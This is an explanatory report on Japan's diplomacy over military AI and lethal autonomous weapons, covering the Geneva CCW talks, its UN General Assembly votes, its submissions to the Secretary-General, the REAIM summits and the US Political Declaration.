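# Japan and military AI: its UN General Assembly votes, its submissions to the Secretary-General, the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration

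## Where are rules for military AI discussed, and what can each forum decide?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as sorting satellite photographs, planning the supply of spare parts and guiding weapons. Since 2014 governments have been discussing in Geneva whether weapons that choose their own targets need separate rules. From 2023 the discussion spread to votes in the UN General Assembly, a series of international summits and a declaration that the United States drafted. Japan has taken part in all of these. How far its votes and endorsements commit it depends on whether the forum can make treaties or only collect statements of intent, which no parliament has to ratify.

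### Autonomous weapons and the rest of military AI

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The operator decides to launch it and may set an area, a time limit and a type of target, but sensors and software determine which particular vehicle or person it hits. The operator of an ordinary guided missile chooses the particular target.

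UN documents usually use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for autonomous weapons that can kill. States have never agreed on a legal definition. The closest is from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which states discuss LAWS in Geneva. The draft definition in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons and technical components that work together as one system and can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. The experts accepted this wording provisionally, pending consensus on the whole text. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), their final version, of September 2026, excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the moment to strike.

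Most military AI falls outside that description. Software that forecasts when a truck engine will fail is logistics, and software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is intelligence analysis, so long as a person decides what to do about them. Decision-support programs come closest to the description. They rank possible targets, and a commander approves or rejects each one. The program is not an autonomous weapon because a human formally makes the choice, but in practice an officer with a few seconds per suggestion may approve whatever the program suggests. This habit is known as automation bias, and the experts' September text asks states to guard against it. A rule confined to LAWS would not cover most such programs, which is one reason some governments wanted a wider discussion of military AI.

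International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. These duties apply to any weapon. Governments disagree about whether these duties are enough for a machine that selects its own targets, or whether states need a new legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds those who join it.

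### The CCW and the consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that, according to Le Poidevin of Reuters, regulates or bans types of weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its restrictions are in five protocols, each about a kind of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that have separately accepted it. Supporters of a LAWS treaty often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026.

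The convention has 128 parties. They include all the major military powers, unlike the parties to some other weapons treaties, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a text from the Dutch mission in Geneva. The parties meet once a year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years. They set up the GGE on LAWS in 2016, and it began work in 2017. The GGE drafts and recommends measures for the parties to decide on, but cannot make law itself.

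Both levels work by consensus, so a text passes only if no delegation objects. A government can let through a text it dislikes by staying silent, or block one that nearly every other state supports. The same rule applies to procedural decisions. Delegations agreed on a president for the annual meeting of November 2025 on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that it lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

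In 2023 the parties gave the GGE three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same document because it could become either a protocol or a set of guidelines. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that by September 2025 a group of 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating from, and that a year later the number had passed 70. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), which presented the group's position to the parties in November 2025, lists France, Germany and Italy among the supporting states, but not Japan.

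The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told the parties (United Nations, 2026). Hours earlier, diplomats had doubted that the United States and Russia would accept it. Under the report, states should keep LAWS under a responsible human chain of command, limit an operation's duration, area and types of target, and ensure, as far as feasible, that someone can stop the weapon. The report also states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of IHL and had not agreed on what to prohibit.

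### What the Review Conference of November 2026 decided

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with these elements. The United States and the treaty supporters brought incompatible plans, which 日本時事新聞 describes from the working papers. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS, and that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of meetings in 2027 to draft a protocol within a year. They thought delegations should settle their remaining disagreements through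 negotiation instead of continuing to discuss them. An intermediate proposal called for a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, reports from the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported this proposal early in the week.

Løvold's account of the last night shows how the consensus rule worked in practice. Russia had blocked the agenda at the start of the week in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegations spent the week in informal sessions. On Friday they were discussing a "framework protocol". The proposal then became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts and a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. Under the draft at around two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including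 prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The meeting ended on Saturday 21 November. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026), the Reuters report, confirms that states agreed to two more years of talks to develop rules and left open whether those rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries had backed binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them. The GGE's earlier task covered only the elements of an instrument, but it must now write the instrument itself. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028 with a recommendation on the instrument's legal form, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol.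 The GGE must agree on that recommendation by consensus too.

Opinions of the result differ. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That slightly overstates the US gain, since the United States had asked for five years and an expressly non-binding text, but got two years and no decision on whether the text would be binding. The treaty supporters gave up more. They got neither a mandate to negotiate nor any agreed content for a protocol, and any one of 128 governments can still block a protocol in 2028.

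### Three routes outside the CCW

States can avoid that veto in the General Assembly, where each UN member has one vote and resolutions pass by majority. A draft on disarmament goes first to the First Committee, which handles the subject, and then to the full Assembly, so states normally vote on it twice. In October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5 to adopt a draft urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it, and either could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

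A majority vote in the UN General Assembly produces a recommendation. Resolution 80/57, of 2025, "calls upon" the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". States that voted yes have taken a public position that other governments can cite against them, but they have accepted no legal duty to negotiate. Resolutions can carry some indirect legal weight, which depends partly on the size of the majority and on which states are missing from it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that resolutions may help to show that states regard a rule as law. It found that the resolutions before it did not establish this, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained.

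The Assembly can also start work on an issue. It has asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on LAWS and has called consultations open to all members. It can also adopt a treaty, though the treaty binds only the states that join it. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. In December 2024 the Assembly opened a second line of work, on AI in the military domain as a whole, with resolution 79/239. The draft of resolution 80/57 calls for this work and the work on LAWS to complement each other.

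REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. It has no founding treaty or fixed membership. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend, and at the end states can endorse a text, which means supporting it publicly without taking on a legal obligation. There is no vote, and a government that declines to endorse the text does not stop others from endorsing it. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including decision support and intelligence analysis.

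The United States used the summit in The Hague to present its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Breaking Defense (2023) described it as a set of non-binding best practices and principles, based on Pentagon policies and meant to guide all military uses of AI. The reasoning behind it was partly an argument against a LAWS treaty, which American officials feared would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it and ignore algorithms that fail outside weapons. The second concern is hard to dismiss because the definition of LAWS leaves out so much military AI. But it does not show that weapons need no binding rules, and a state can consistently want both those rules and broader principles for military AI.

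A state that endorses the Declaration promises to apply its measures at home. The promise needs no ratification, and no court can enforce it. It can still have an effect if the state's defence ministry writes the measures into its own directives, which bind its officers.

| Forum | Subject | How it decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW and its GGE | LAWS | Consensus of the parties; one objection blocks | A protocol binds the states that accept it; the GGE's reports bind nobody |
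| UN General Assembly | LAWS and, separately, military AI | Majority vote | Resolutions recommend |
| REAIM summits | All military AI | Each state chooses whether to endorse | None; a political commitment |
| Political Declaration | All military AI and autonomy | The US leads; each state chooses whether to endorse | None; a political commitment |

### Japan's general line

Japan works in all four forums and ranks them. Its delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, explained the ranking in a January 2025 briefing, 軍縮会議日本政府代表部's *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025). Japan holds that rules on LAWS belong in the CCW because they will be effective only if the major powers, including those with advanced technology, help make them by consensus. It welcomes the talks on responsible military AI and hopes that they will complement and reinforce the CCW's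 work. In every forum it wants to balance humanitarian and security considerations. Onishi (2026) repeated this as parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs in *Statement by H.E. Mr. ONISHI Yohei*, asking states to weigh both the risks and the benefits of the technology.

Two months before the Review Conference, Japan's disarmament ambassador took the same position. In *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, Ichikawa (2026) called for norms "both universal and effective" and for further talks among the 128 parties, "including major players", towards "rules that can command consensus". She hoped the conference would let the GGE advance its work but did not ask for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Judging by that statement, the November outcome was close to what Japan had wanted.

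The alternative is a treaty that willing states negotiate among themselves. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who expects treaty supporters to consider this if the next two years bring nothing. The model is the Oslo Process, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 after CCW members had failed to agree on a negotiation. Japan joined that convention, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Japan warns against the same result for LAWS, where a treaty would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. This is a serious concern for a country next to China, Russia and North Korea, but consensus in the CCW only partly addresses it, because a major power can let a protocol pass in Geneva and then decline to ratify it.

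## How has Japan voted in the General Assembly?

Japan voted for the General Assembly's 2023 and 2025 resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but in 2025 it abstained on the two paragraphs that mentioned negotiations. That year it also voted for a resolution on military AI in general and abstained on one about AI in the command of nuclear weapons. In the General Assembly Japan has to vote yes, vote no or abstain, whereas the CCW's consensus rule allows it to take part in the Geneva talks for years without voting on a treaty.

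Resolutions open with preambular paragraphs, which give background and reasons. The operative paragraphs after them contain the requests and decisions. Any delegation can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph before the vote on the whole text, so a government can withhold support from one paragraph and still vote for the resolution. The paragraph stays in if most states vote for it. A total such as 152-4-11 gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

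### From a report to talks in New York

Austria proposed the first LAWS resolution, 78/241, which the Assembly adopted on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Jiji Press's *U.N. General Assembly Adopts 1st Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) lists Japan and the United States among the supporters. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted no, and China, North Korea, Israel and Iran were among those that abstained. The Assembly affirmed that the UN Charter and IHL apply to LAWS, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them a year later. Voting yes committed Japan to almost nothing, and even states that had voted no could submit their views.

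Russia nevertheless considered the draft a threat to the Geneva talks. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023), the Russian delegate argued that the wording showed an intention to move the subject out of the GGE. He also complained that the draft dwelt on the risks of autonomous weapons and left out their advantages, such as fewer human errors, and he opposed any treaty or moratorium. Japan's disarmament ambassador, by contrast, welcomed the draft in *Statement of H.E. Mr Ichiro Ogasawara* (2023), saying it would give "renewed impetus" to the GGE, which he called the most appropriate venue for making rules on LAWS. Events since then favour Japan's reading, since the subject has come back to the Assembly every year but each resolution has left the drafting of rules to Geneva.

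The United States voted yes with conditions. Its delegate thought the Secretary-General's report could help the GGE, but rejected any parallel process outside the CCW and said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States thought the best basis for progress was a set of draft articles on how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which it had submitted to the GGE in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. At this point Japan and the United States were voting the same way for similar reasons.

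In resolution 79/62 (2024), the Assembly moved from requesting a report to calling a meeting about it. The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution scheduled two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members, international organisations, the ICRC and civil society, and required them to complement the GGE and support its mandate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) describes the consultations as a new forum under UN auspices, which is generous given that they lasted two days and could not make decisions. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, blames a few highly militarised states for reducing the resolution's scope in *161 states vote against the machine at the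 UN General Assembly* (2024). The talks still let states discuss ethics and human rights, which get less attention in Geneva.

Stop Killer Robots does not list Japan among the co-sponsors. Japan's vote on 79/62 is unconfirmed because the campaign's account gives only the totals. Japan very likely voted yes, since it supported the 2023 resolution and a stronger one in 2025, and only 18 states voted no or abstained. A yes vote also required only that Japan let the talks take place.

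The informal consultations in New York opened on 12 May 2025, and the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, briefed delegations on the work in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists speakers including China, the United States, South Korea, the European Union, and Australia, which delivered a statement for a group of states. Whether Japan belonged to that group or spoke for itself is unconfirmed. A later vote gives some idea of Japan's attitude to the talks. In November 2025 the First Committee voted separately on a paragraph that noted them "with appreciation". Japan voted for the paragraph, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

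### "With a view to future negotiations"

In Resolution 80/57 (2025), the Assembly itself pointed towards negotiations for the first time. The resolution's third operative paragraph includes the phrase "with a view to future negotiations", but sets no date and does not specify whether the result should be binding.

The committee adopted the draft on 6 November by 156-5-8, and the Assembly followed on 1 December by 164-6-7. In the committee, Japan voted for the text as a whole and for nine of the eleven paragraphs put to a separate vote, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). It abstained on the operative paragraph about future negotiations, which passed by 135-5-13. It also abstained on a preambular paragraph, which passed by 135-3-14, about the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument that would prohibit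 some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

The abstention on the preamble is the more revealing of the two. In the 2024 resolution, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the final text of 80/57, notes only his calls to "commence" them, and the same sentence includes his remark that the CCW's work is moving in the right direction. A state could note these calls without agreeing with them, but Japan still did not want to be on record supporting a sentence about a treaty.

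Most of Japan's partners supported the paragraph on future negotiations. In the G7, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom voted for it, Japan abstained, and the United States voted no. Of the seven countries behind the 2023 draft articles, Australia, Canada, Poland and the United Kingdom voted yes, Japan and South Korea abstained, and the United States voted no. One possible explanation for the abstentions is that countries with a threatening neighbour want to keep their options open. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania also abstained. But Estonia and Finland, which both border Russia, voted yes, so geography can explain only part of the pattern.

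Japan gave no separate explanation of its vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists an explanation that the United Kingdom delivered for a group of states but doesn't name the members, so Japan may have been one of them. Japan's wish for rules that the major powers accept, binding or not, would explain its abstention, since the United States, Russia and Israel voted against the paragraph and China and India abstained. But the paragraph left the work in the CCW, where each of those governments keeps its veto, so Japan could have voted for it without giving up the consensus rule.

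Japan is a party to the CCW, so the call for negotiations in resolution 80/57 applies to it as well. Other governments can cite Japan's vote for the whole text as support for the resolution's general statements, such as that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with IHL, or that the role of humans in the use of force is important. If they cite the call for negotiations, Japan can reply that it abstained on it. Japan also chose not to co-sponsor the draft, although it sponsors many disarmament texts. At the same session it sponsored drafts on the nuclear test ban and on transparency in armaments, as well as its own annual resolution on nuclear disarmament.

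The 2026 draft went further by calling for a move to negotiations, and the First Committee adopted it on 29 October by 163-5-9. It received seven more votes in favour than in 2025 despite the stronger request, a result Stop Killer Robots celebrated in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Japan's vote is unconfirmed, as is any vote by the full Assembly as of early December 2026. If the committee voted separately on the call to negotiate, Japan's vote on that would be more informative than a yes to the whole text. Ichikawa's statement of the month before suggests that Japan had not changed its position.

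### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Japan has been more willing to support the Assembly's work on military AI as a whole. In 2023, Ogasawara told the First Committee that there was an "urgent need" to discuss military AI so that its use would be responsible, transparent and based on international law. Resolution 79/239, of 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the subject, as 78/241 had done for LAWS. The draft passed by 165-2-6 in committee and 159-2-5 in the Assembly, according to Reaching Critical Will. Its list does not show how each country voted, so Japan's vote on this resolution is also unconfirmed.

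Committee votes by country are available for the next resolution, 80/58 of 2025. The text passed by 163-5-5 in committee and by 167-5-5 in the Assembly. In committee, Japan voted for the text as a whole and for all seven operative paragraphs put to a separate vote. Its ally, the United States, voted against the text as a whole and six of those paragraphs, while China voted for the resolution.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes the resolution's purpose as greater international scrutiny of the risks. Supporting it requires less of Japan than supporting the LAWS resolutions, because a government can vote for scrutiny, and so accept further UN discussion, without deciding whether it wants a treaty.

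### The abstention on AI in nuclear command

Japan abstained on resolution 80/23, which concerns the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. AI could help to sort the warning data, but a false alarm that nobody questioned could start a nuclear war. Mexico brought the draft to the First Committee in 2025, where it passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

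The first operative paragraph, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Japan abstained, although it has repeatedly called on the nuclear powers to keep humans in control. In a short statement, *Japan Explanation of Vote (Cluster 1)* (2025), its delegation to the Conference on Disarmament recognised the importance of the topic and praised Mexico for revising the draft. It said Japan abstained "considering the risks and opportunities associated with AI" and the need to balance them.

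This reason does not fit the first paragraph well. The demand for human control covers systems "that integrate artificial intelligence technology", which implies that states may use AI in them as long as people stay in charge. A government that sees benefits in AI for early warning could accept that. Japan may have objected to something else in the draft. Two paragraphs, one preambular and one operative, received less support than the text as a whole, with 94 and 101 votes in favour, but Japan named neither.

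Japan could also clarify its position through separate votes on parts of a resolution and through its explanations of vote. It supported the LAWS resolution but abstained on the sentences it disliked. It abstained on the whole nuclear command resolution. Neither Japan nor any other delegation asked for a separate vote on that resolution's human control paragraph, which would have let Japan support the paragraph alone, and Japan did not endorse the principle of human control in its explanation of vote.

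A more likely reason is Japan's general approach to nuclear weapons. Japan depends on American nuclear forces for protection, and the United States opposed the draft. In the same statement, the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament explained its vote against a resolution on the treaty banning nuclear weapons by saying that progress requires engagement with the states that have them. It then promised Mexico further dialogue, with a "realistic and pragmatic approach" to nuclear disarmament. Japan may have abstained because it agreed with the draft's aim but did not want to confront the nuclear powers over it. This is an inference, since the only reason Japan gave was the balance of risks and opportunities. The abstention does not contradict Japan's call for human control, but it makes the call less persuasive, because other governments can point out that Japan did not vote for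 it. It is unconfirmed whether the committee voted on a similar draft in 2026 and, if so, how Japan voted.

### How the United States moved away

By 2025 the United States was voting against all three kinds of resolution. The table compares its votes with Japan's. Both countries' votes for 2025 and 2026 are from the First Committee.

| Resolution | Main request | Result in the full Assembly | Japan | United States |
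|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023), LAWS | A report on governments' views | 152-4-11 | Yes | Yes |
| 79/62 (2024), LAWS | Two days of talks in New York | 166-3-15 | Unconfirmed, probably yes | Unconfirmed |
| 79/239 (2024), military AI | A report on governments' views | 159-2-5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 80/57 (2025), LAWS | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 164-6-7 | Yes, but abstained on two paragraphs | No |
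| 80/58 (2025), military AI | More international scrutiny of the risks | 167-5-5 | Yes | No |
| 80/23 (2025), AI in nuclear command | Keep human control and oversight | 118-9-44 | Abstained | No |
| 2026 draft, LAWS | Move to negotiations in the CCW | Unconfirmed; 163-5-9 in committee | Unconfirmed | No |

The change probably came between the 2024 and 2025 sessions, when the US administration also changed. In 2024, Russia, Iran and Israel asked for votes on the military AI draft, according to Reaching Critical Will. In 2025, the United States joined them.

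The American objections on LAWS were mainly about procedure. In the United Nations list for 2025, the United States voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs, including those on the application of international law, the danger of an arms race and the need for an inclusive multilateral approach. The four it opposed concerned the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, the New York talks, future negotiations and the decision to put LAWS on the next session's agenda. The American delegate had taken a similar position in 2023, opposing both a parallel process and treaty negotiations. The United States therefore moved from yes to no partly because the resolution had become stronger.

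That cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States also became more hostile to UN disarmament texts that had nothing to do with AI. In 2025 it requested votes on drafts about environmental norms in arms control and confidence-building in Central Africa, both of which had passed without a vote the year before. By the United Nations' count, the committee adopted 63 texts in 2025, only 14 of them without a vote. There were exceptions. The United States' *Explanation of vote*, for example, welcomes the consensus on a working group about the security of information technology.

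Japan kept its earlier position while its ally, the United States, changed its own. In 2025 Japan voted for the LAWS and military AI texts that the United States opposed, though it went no further than abstaining on negotiations and nuclear command. Both governments still think the CCW is the right place to make rules on LAWS, but they now disagree about whether the Assembly should discuss the subject at all, and Japan voted to keep it on the agenda.

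## What did Japan tell the UN Secretary-General?

In a working paper of 24 May 2024, Japan told the Secretary-General that states should not permit two classes of autonomous weapon and should limit the use of the others, but that the rules need not be legally binding (Japan, 2024). Japan submitted the paper in reply to the General Assembly's request for views on LAWS. It answered the later request, about other military AI, in a paper of 11 April 2025 that proposed no new prohibitions (Japan, 2025). The two papers help explain why Japan voted for the LAWS resolutions but abstained on a sentence about a treaty.

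### Which weapons the 2024 paper covers

The paper uses the usual description of an autonomous weapon, one that acts "without further intervention by an operator" once activated, and limits it to lethal force. Japan took this description from *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which it proposed to the GGE jointly with Australia, Canada, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The description covers both systems that people have tightly constrained before launch and systems that they have not constrained at all.

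Japan does not classify these systems by their degree of autonomy alone. It argues that a fixed threshold would be hard to draw because autonomy is a spectrum and technology keeps changing. The GGE had reached much the same conclusion by consensus in 2018. A ranking by autonomy alone would, for example, put some automatic air and missile defences near the top. Yet several governments wanted to leave these defences out of the definition, according to the Secretary-General's 2024 report to the UN General Assembly, because they are defensive, follow fixed rules and have caused no legal controversy in decades of use.

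Japan also fears that rules aimed at a technology rather than at weapons would discourage civilian research on the same software. This is a reason to draft a treaty carefully rather than to go without one. Ireland, which wants a treaty, likewise preferred to describe autonomous weapons by what they do, according to *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots.

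Japan proposes asking two questions instead of setting a threshold: which functions make a weapon impossible to use lawfully, and which limits would keep other weapons within the law. States could work on both questions without first agreeing on a definition of LAWS.

### What Japan would forbid

Japan would prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used in line with IHL. It gives the example of systems designed to target civilians. IHL already prohibits such weapons, autonomous or not, so this part of the proposal would not change the law.

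Its other prohibition would cover lethal autonomous systems that operate "completely without human involvement". Japan describes these as systems that lack an appropriate level of human judgment and that nobody can operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

Japan's ban goes further than the draft articles. Under Article 1, states must not design autonomous weapons to attack civilians, to make attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to make attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible. The rule on responsibility is the closest to Japan's ban, but a state might claim to satisfy it by naming an officer who had little influence on what the weapon did. Japan also went further than Australia, one of its co-sponsors. Both governments accept that IHL does not expressly require human involvement. Australia therefore opposed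 a standard of human control, according to Automated Decision Research, whereas Japan concluded that armed forces cannot ensure compliance with IHL unless people are involved.

Japan has two arguments for that conclusion. The first is that, without human involvement, a system may not do what its users intended and may harm civilians. The second is about accountability, since IHL binds the parties to a conflict and not their machines, and investigators may be unable to identify the commander or operator responsible for an attack. Only the first argument depends on the state of technology. Japan writes that "at least in the present moment" fully autonomous lethal systems have "not necessarily" reached the stage of ensuring compliance with IHL, which suggests that it might reconsider if they did. However, better software would not make a machine accountable, so Japan could keep the ban based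 on the second argument alone.

The ban is much narrower than the description of the weapons under discussion. A weapon fits the description if no operator intervenes after activation. To fall under the ban, it must also lack human involvement before activation, when a commander would normally decide where, when and against what to use it. Japan's statement about its own forces is equally narrow. It says that Japan does not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". Japan could therefore develop weapons that choose their own targets, as long as people remain involved. It wants that freedom because it expects weapons with some autonomous functions to reduce human error, improve compliance with IHL and save manpower.

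### One drone under different orders

Suppose a commander expects enemy landing craft to approach an island. She launches an armed drone that will attack only landing craft, within an area of sea ten kilometres across, and will deactivate itself after forty minutes. She knows from tests how reliably it distinguishes landing craft from fishing boats, and she has checked that no ferries are due. The drone selects which craft to hit, so it fits Japan's description of an autonomous weapon. But Japan would not forbid it, because the commander has exercised judgment and a chain of command is responsible for the launch.

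A computer program might instead launch the same drone with no limit on area or time, and with no officer authorising the flight or taking responsibility for it. Japan's ban on systems without human involvement is aimed at this kind of case. But the drone's hardware and target-recognition software are the same in both cases, so an inspector who examined only the drone could not tell which case it was. A government might argue that the ban does not apply, because Japan's wording refers to systems that cannot operate under a commander, and this drone can. The flight would still break Japan's separate rule that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of command.

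The case is harder when a commander signs the order but lets the drone search a whole province for "military vehicles" for a week, and has only a vague idea of how it recognises them. A person is involved, so the drone does not operate "completely without human involvement", but her judgment may fall short of "an appropriate level". Japan sets no threshold, though it requires commanders to have sufficient information about the weapon. It adds that "meaningful" involvement may vary with the weapon's characteristics, performance and operational status and with future technology. Several governments were stricter in their replies to the Secretary-General, insisting that human input is not enough if it has no real effect on how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

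### Limits on the weapons Japan would allow

For all other autonomous weapons, Japan wants states to control the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, for example with self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. Such limits help a commander predict what the weapon will do. She can check a small area for civilians shortly before an attack, but she cannot rule out civilians across a province for the coming week. The GGE's report of September 2026 includes a similar list, so this part of Japan's paper is close to what all the CCW's parties accepted. But Japan gives no figures and would let states take "risk mitigation measures" instead of imposing restrictions. Those measures include reducing bias, training users and monitoring systems that continue to learn after deployment.

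For details Japan refers readers to the draft articles, which apply each main principle of IHL to autonomous weapons:

- **Distinction:** Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, and the weapon must be reliable enough to direct force at them in the circumstances.
- **Proportionality:** A commander must not use the weapon after assessing that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The assessment should consider how many civilians and lawful targets are likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, and how well it tells them apart.
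- **Precautions:** Planners must assess which precautions are feasible, such as changing the time or place, warning civilians or monitoring the weapon.

The articles leave much to the commander's own assessment. Article 2 requires good faith and due diligence from anyone who relies on autonomous functions, but it makes allowance for urgency and a lack of alternatives. Under Article 7, the articles create no legal obligation. Even if every state adopted them, the law would not change, but governments would share an account of what it requires.

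Support for the draft articles has grown slowly. Poland joined the six original sponsors in May 2023, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The sponsors, who still included Japan and now also Czechia, submitted the text again in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

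On accountability, Japan repeats the GGE's agreed principle that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Under the draft articles, states should apply this principle by training their personnel in IHL, having laws that let them punish violations, and reporting and investigating incidents. They should also give operators controls that are easy to understand.

Japan also wants states to review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Japan would let each country choose its method and encourage governments to share guidelines and good practices. Such reviews are a weak check on other countries' weapons because, as governments pointed out in their replies to the Secretary-General, no rule prescribes how to conduct a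 review or requires a state to publish the result. A weapon that keeps learning may also change after its review, which makes the monitoring Japan recommends more important.

### Effective rules or a treaty?

In the most disputed sentence of its 2024 paper, Japan writes that the GGE's work requires "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It supports this with its usual argument that rules work only if the technologically advanced states help to make them by consensus, and suggests codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations as ways to make steady progress.

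The Secretary-General drew the opposite conclusion from the replies he received. In his July 2024 report to the UN General Assembly (A/79/88), he called on states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. He argued that time for preventive action was running out, and that these weapons could strain or even erode existing law. He also considers it "morally repugnant" for machines to have the power and discretion to kill people, however well the weapons work. Governments that supported him added that a treaty could clarify how IHL applies, fill gaps in the law and prevent countries from adopting conflicting national rules. Some of them would accept voluntary measures, but only until negotiations on a treaty began.

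Stop Killer Robots supports the same deadline. Its monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, counted 58 submissions from states and groups of states, of which 35 favoured negotiating a treaty and 47 favoured some kind of prohibition or regulation. By September 2026 it had recorded general support for a binding instrument from 130 states. Mary Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, argued in a statement from Human Rights Watch (2019) that Japan knew "the value of taking an independent and principled position" from its support for the treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions.

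Japan responds that the numbers leave out the states that matter most, which it considers a particular danger in a "challenging security environment". Its position on landmines weakens this argument. Japan remains committed to the mine-ban treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined, and Japan held the presidency of the treaty's annual meeting in 2025. It evidently thinks a treaty can be worthwhile without those states. Japan could reply that autonomous weapons are more useful to its defence than mines. Its remarks about manpower suggest this, but it does not make that argument in the paper.

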